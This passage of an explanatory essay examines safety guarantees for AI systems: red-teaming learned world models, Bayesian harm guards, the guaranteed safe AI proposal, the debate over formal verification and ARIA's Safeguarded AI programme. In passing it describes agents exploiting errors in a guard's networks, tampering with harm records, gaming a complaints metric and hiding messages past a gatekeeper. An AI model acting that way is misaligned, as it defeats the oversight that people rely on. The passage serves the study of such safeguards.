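Only random testing and transferred guarantees put an upper bound on the failure rate. But a policy with a better certificate doesn't always do better against a particular attack, as CAROL's experiments show.

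### Red-teaming the model

The transferred guarantee depends on the learned model, so a red team can also search for states and actions where the model's predictions are wrong. In the warehouse, the team could begin by asking forklift drivers which routes they use and comparing their answers with the conditions in the training data. This might reveal the danger in the shortcut before any robot drives through it.

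Engineers can use model exploitation to find errors in the model. They train a policy to score as highly as possible in the model, then check its most surprising successes in the real environment. In *World-VLA-Loop*, the robot arm that moved in front of the cube exposed a spatial error this way. The robust bound calculation also shows which rows' permitted errors raise the policy's failure bound the most, and engineers should test those rows first.

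Suppose the engineers claim that the model's error is at most 0.001 everywhere, and the model predicts no collisions in the shortcut. If the claim is true, the real risk there is at most 0.1% per trip, and the chance of at least one collision in 29 staged trips is at most 2.9%. If the real risk is instead 10% per trip, that chance is 95%. A collision during the staged trips is therefore strong evidence against the claim.

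A collision is weaker evidence against the model if the team tests all 40 state-action pairs. With 29 trips for each pair, the chance of at least one collision could be as high as 69% even if the claim is true for every pair. The team should therefore retest any pair that had a collision, using new trips, before concluding that the model is wrong there.

A confirmed error affects the guarantee for every policy that might use the shortcut. The engineers have to enlarge the uncertainty set, or collect more data and refit the model, and then recalculate the bounds. If the search finds nothing, it may still have missed an error, so they can shrink the uncertainty set only if the new trips support a tighter statistical bound.

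A tested system can sometimes reveal errors in the simulation used to test it. To test agents on realistic tasks, OpenAI uses a language model to simulate the responses of software tools. Inconsistencies in these responses can show an agent that its environment is artificial. When an agent mentions an inconsistency in its reasoning, developers can compare the simulated response with the real tool's and correct the simulator if it is wrong.

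## Can such guarantees cover general-purpose AI systems?

The warehouse robot has ten states and one way to fail. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes software, gives advice and operates tools, affects the world through its users' computers and decisions, so nobody can list the states of its environment. The guaranteed safe AI programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to cover these systems too.

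### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes what would happen after each output of the AI system. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about how much risk to accept. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable only as computation grows. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow more outcomes than can really occur.

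Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers built it successfully.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which engineers test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made |
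| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The video models in which engineers train and test robot policies are at level 1. A single system can also mix levels. The proof for the taxiing aircraft, for example, combined hand-written equations of motion with a black-box image generator.

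The ranking doesn't measure accuracy, and a video model may predict what a robot will do in the next second better than any equations. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer models that people can read because learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, and a reader may notice a faulty assumption before it causes an error. If a table gives a collision in the shortcut a probability of zero, a forklift driver can object to that entry. In a neural network, the same assumption is spread over millions of parameters. Regulators and the public can also challenge written assumptions.

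Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. Even when a model is readable, experts can overlook what it leaves out. The sensor model for Ivanov and colleagues' racing car used ordinary geometry that anyone could check, but it omitted reflective walls.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the coupling argument's allowance for model error to apply a proof to the real world. For an assistant that takes 10,000 steps, the model's error would have to be about one in a million per step to keep this allowance to 1%. Counting outcomes can't establish an error that small when nobody can list the states, so one branch of the programme uses Bayesian statistics instead.

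### The most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that checks each action before the system takes it. The guard keeps a list of *theories*, each a complete account of how the world produces observations. Every theory starts with a *prior weight*, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers this weight as data arrive. The guard blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible assigns it too high a probability of harm.

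To decide what is plausible, the guard sorts the theories by their current weight. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share c of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory T*. If c is below αw, then with probability at least 1−α, the following bound holds at every time and for every action x:

P(harm | x, T*, data) ≤ max P(harm | x, T, data), over all plausible theories T.

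The proof is short. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its weight is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the weight ever falls below αw is at most α. The weights add up to 1, so a theory whose weight stays above c always counts as plausible. The maximum therefore includes the true theory's prediction.

Suppose the engineers give a prior weight of 5% to the theory that forklifts use the shortcut, which makes the collision risk 10% per trip, and 95% to the theory that the shortcut is always clear. After 20 uneventful trips, the forklift theory's weight falls to 0.64%. Averaging the two theories gives a risk of 0.06% per trip, so a guard that used this average with a limit of 1% would let the robot through. For 95% confidence, c must be below 0.0025. With c = 0.002, the forklift theory is still plausible, so the bound is 10% and the guard blocks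 the shortcut. The theory drops out after 32 uneventful trips. If it were true, 32 uneventful trips in a row would have a probability of 3.4%, which is within the permitted 5%.

This bound doesn't require independent data, and it remains valid if the policy changes while collecting the data. It mainly assumes that the list of theories is countable and includes the true theory with a positive weight. If no theory on the list includes daytime forklifts, the guard can't warn about them. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight settles on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can still be wrong about harm. The engineers also have to choose c without knowing w.

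A long list of theories can make the guard too cautious, because a theory that fits all the data so far but arbitrarily predicts disaster from an untried action keeps its weight until the robot tries that action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard in a game with ten levers and up to 25 steps per episode. Each pull gave a random reward, and a reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal prior weights, so 95% confidence requires c to be below about 1/20,000. When c was close to zero, the guard blocked nearly every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. It blocked few actions when c was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guard performed much like one that averaged over the theories. Even a guard given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk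 per action, because 25 actions at that limit give a 93% chance of an explosion.

For a general-purpose system, neural networks would have to estimate the weights and search for the alarming theories. The bound doesn't cover these networks' errors, which an agent might learn to exploit, just as a policy can exploit errors in a learned model of its environment. Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent this. An agent might also interfere with the records of harm. "Harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording first fails, so both theories stay plausible. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guard can block the first attempt.

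### A predictor without goals

Later work examines whether the predictor inside the guard could itself be dangerous. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a highly intelligent system with few means of acting and little drive towards goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument.

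Their predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given its training data. The data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A separate guard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too much.

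The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The theorem defines R by grouping randomly initialised predictors according to how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on the arguments that R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare among random predictors. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours predictors with harmful consequences.

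This guarantee is relative because the theorem defines danger by the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would derive from the data. It does not establish that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the work, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act.

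### Harms that the model leaves out

Suppose the warehouse robot's battery can leak toxic fumes. The model's ten states describe only traffic and collisions, so it has no variable for fumes. A total variation distance of zero would guarantee the right probability for every event in the model, but a leak isn't one of those events. More driving data wouldn't help, because nobody records the air quality.

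Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every relevant effect, but no calculation within the model can show that nothing is missing. Allowing a wide range of outcomes helps only with variables the model includes. For example, a model can include a correct upper bound of 50 degrees on a battery's temperature without predicting the exact value, but only if it has a variable for temperature.

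Describing harm in ordinary language partly avoids this problem. A predictor can estimate the probability that "a worker is injured" without a separate variable for each cause. But if its data include nothing about battery fumes, its estimate can be too low.

### People who react to the system

A model fitted to people's past behaviour can become wrong when they adapt to the system, as in the example of pedestrians crossing in front of a faster car. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with *nondeterminism*, which allows a set of behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and proving safety for each one.

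Such guarantees can work for physical safety. Suppose nobody in a warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second, and a robot there can stop within half a second and 40 centimetres. If the robot always keeps 1.4 metres away from people and treats every blind corner as occupied, it never drives into anyone. The guarantee holds even if workers become careless around the robot, as long as they stay within the speed limit.

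No limit comparable to a maximum speed restricts how a user can respond to advice in conversation. If the model allows every response, almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier rejects nearly everything. If the engineers exclude some responses from the model, they need evidence that nobody will respond in those ways, even to an unusually persuasive system. Robotics-inspired guards for language models face the same choice, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains. They rely on learned approximations of the user's future behaviour and the set of safe states, and researchers haven't yet systematically applied robotics methods for determining when such approximations preserve safety.

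A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose a system forecasts the chance that an aisle will be congested, and drivers avoid aisles with high forecasts. If the real chance is 90% minus 0.8 times the forecast, only a forecast of 50% is correct. The method in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues searches for forecasts that remain correct after people see them. When several exist, as with self-fulfilling prophecies, separate code chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria. This handles the feedback only if the predictor can already predict how people will react.

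### Specifications that resist precise wording

"The assistant never gives harmful advice" is hard to state precisely, unlike "the robot does not collide". People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything in the user's life. Engineers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a system trained to minimise complaints may learn to discourage people from complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification may need to be very accurate to prevent a capable optimiser from exploiting its errors.

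Learning the specification from people's choices is difficult because most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, are compatible with several interpretations of what people want. Keeping a probability distribution over possible interpretations lets a guard act on the more cautious ones, but the distribution must include the intended one.

Some specifications are easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian, even though nobody can define precisely what it means to recognise every pedestrian correctly.

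A precise rule may still be impossible to enforce without error. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. For example, a ban on programs that run forever is precise, but Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it breaks the ban. A guard can still avoid passing any forbidden program by passing only programs with a proof that they stop, but it then blocks some harmless ones. The theorem therefore does not rule out one-sided safety guarantees, although blocking useful outputs can create risks of its own.

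### The dispute over formal verification

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the software developer who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one tool among several but thinks its advocates promise too much. One of his objections is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat the model's rounded arithmetic as exact also may not apply to the program that runs.

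Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme based on the proposal, agrees that the parameters are intractable and thinks the verifier should check what the AI system produces. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, describes a *gatekeeper* that accepts a solution only if the system also supplies a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program can check the proof, however the system found it. Ammann adds a defence against hidden messages. If the task has only one correct solution, the system can either give it or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Checking outputs answers the objection when a gatekeeper can check them before use, as with software or a delivery plan. A neural network that steers a robot continuously must still be verified itself or have a verified backup that can take over.

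Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

The sharpest disagreement concerns machines that make DNA. An earlier paper by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed requiring such machines to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take about a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro replies that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it can't make anything else. Such a proof is much more feasible, but it guarantees only that the machine follows the list. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe.

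Ammann suggests a broader test. Scientists would check whether each protein of a virus could help the virus enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require a simulation of the whole body. But it covers only harm by infection. Andrew Dickson, another critic, points out that a sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it into human DNA.

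Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. He cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He argues that for biological and social threats, scientists lack both adequate models and the initial measurements those models would need. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

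Ammann replies that a safety model has to be sound but needn't be precise. For example, proving that a temperature stays below a limit doesn't require predicting its exact value. She also accepts a narrower scope than the proposal's title suggests. She thinks the approach suits areas with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, in her view, because natural language is too open. General coverage would have to come from many separate applications.

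Part of this dispute is about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson calls a predicted failure rate an estimate, while Dalrymple and colleagues also count a sound upper bound that depends on stated assumptions as a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds argues that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its developers really believed they had a guarantee. But a relative guarantee depends on its model, so checking that model during use is consistent with having a guarantee. The wording still matters, since an operator who takes "guaranteed safe" literally may see no need for a monitor.

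The evidence favours the critics who doubt that anyone can build sound models and specifications for open-ended settings. In Delgrange and colleagues' tests, the bounds were too loose to limit the failure probability even for simulated tasks with at most eight numbers in the state. For language-model agents, Dual-Frontier's guarantee covered only requests similar to those in its calibration data. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a working demonstration, which would be better evidence than further argument.

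### The Safeguarded AI programme

A programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

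In November 2025, the programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that the competition would probably have ended without a winner. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to open-source tools that people and AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

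The programme also changed its applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems under computer control in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA attributes this to the speed of AI progress, which it says had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. Existing projects could continue, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet.

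In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient to AI. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

None of these reasons is that the original approach had failed. The decision to rely on general models for proofs also weakens one of Dickson's doubts, that AI would help with verification too late to matter. But the new focus avoids the hardest part of the dispute. A program's code determines what it does on each input, so proving that it meets its specification takes a much smaller model of the world than proving something about advice or medicine. The proof still needs some model, because attackers have broken into formally verified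 systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

### Certifying what an agent knows, one transition at a time

A different approach starts from the agent's behaviour. An agent that plans well must act as if it knows how its environment responds, even if nobody has given it a model. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) shows how to extract parts of this implicit model and check them separately.

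To test a single transition, such as "driving forward from the crossing leads to a blocked aisle", they offer the agent two goals. One is to make the transition happen exactly r times in n attempts, and the other is to make it happen exactly r+1 times. The agent's first action reveals which goal it has chosen. If the transition has probability p, the goal with r occurrences is at least as likely to succeed when

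p ≤ (r+1)/(n+1).

Raising r from zero therefore shows where the agent's preference switches. Suppose p is 3.2% and n is 99. A perfect agent prefers three blockages to two, because 3.2% is above 3%, and three to four, because 3.2% is below 4%. The method estimates p as 3.5%, the midpoint between 3% and 4%.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it achieves at least a share 1−d of the best possible success rate on the test goals, with d below one half, the error of the estimate is at most

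(1/(2(n+1)) + d·p(1−p)) / (1−2d).

In the example, this is half a percentage point for a perfect agent and about one point when d is 10%. Earlier work required the agent to do well on every goal up to a given length, and its error bound shrank only with the square root of n. Lu and colleagues prove that this requirement is too strong, because for any imperfect agent whose fixed rule depends only on the current state and goal, and any d below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal on which its success rate falls below the required share.

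Certifying transitions separately suits an agent whose success depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. Engineers can ignore errors in places the agent never uses. However, the theory assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, which excludes most settings where people use general-purpose agents. The algorithm also checks that the true transition probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices, so engineers must already know that probability from data or from the design of the environment.

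This kind of certificate covers what the agent knows, but not what it does. An agent that passes the test for the shortcut may know the collision risk to within half a percentage point and still take it if its goal rewards the time saved.
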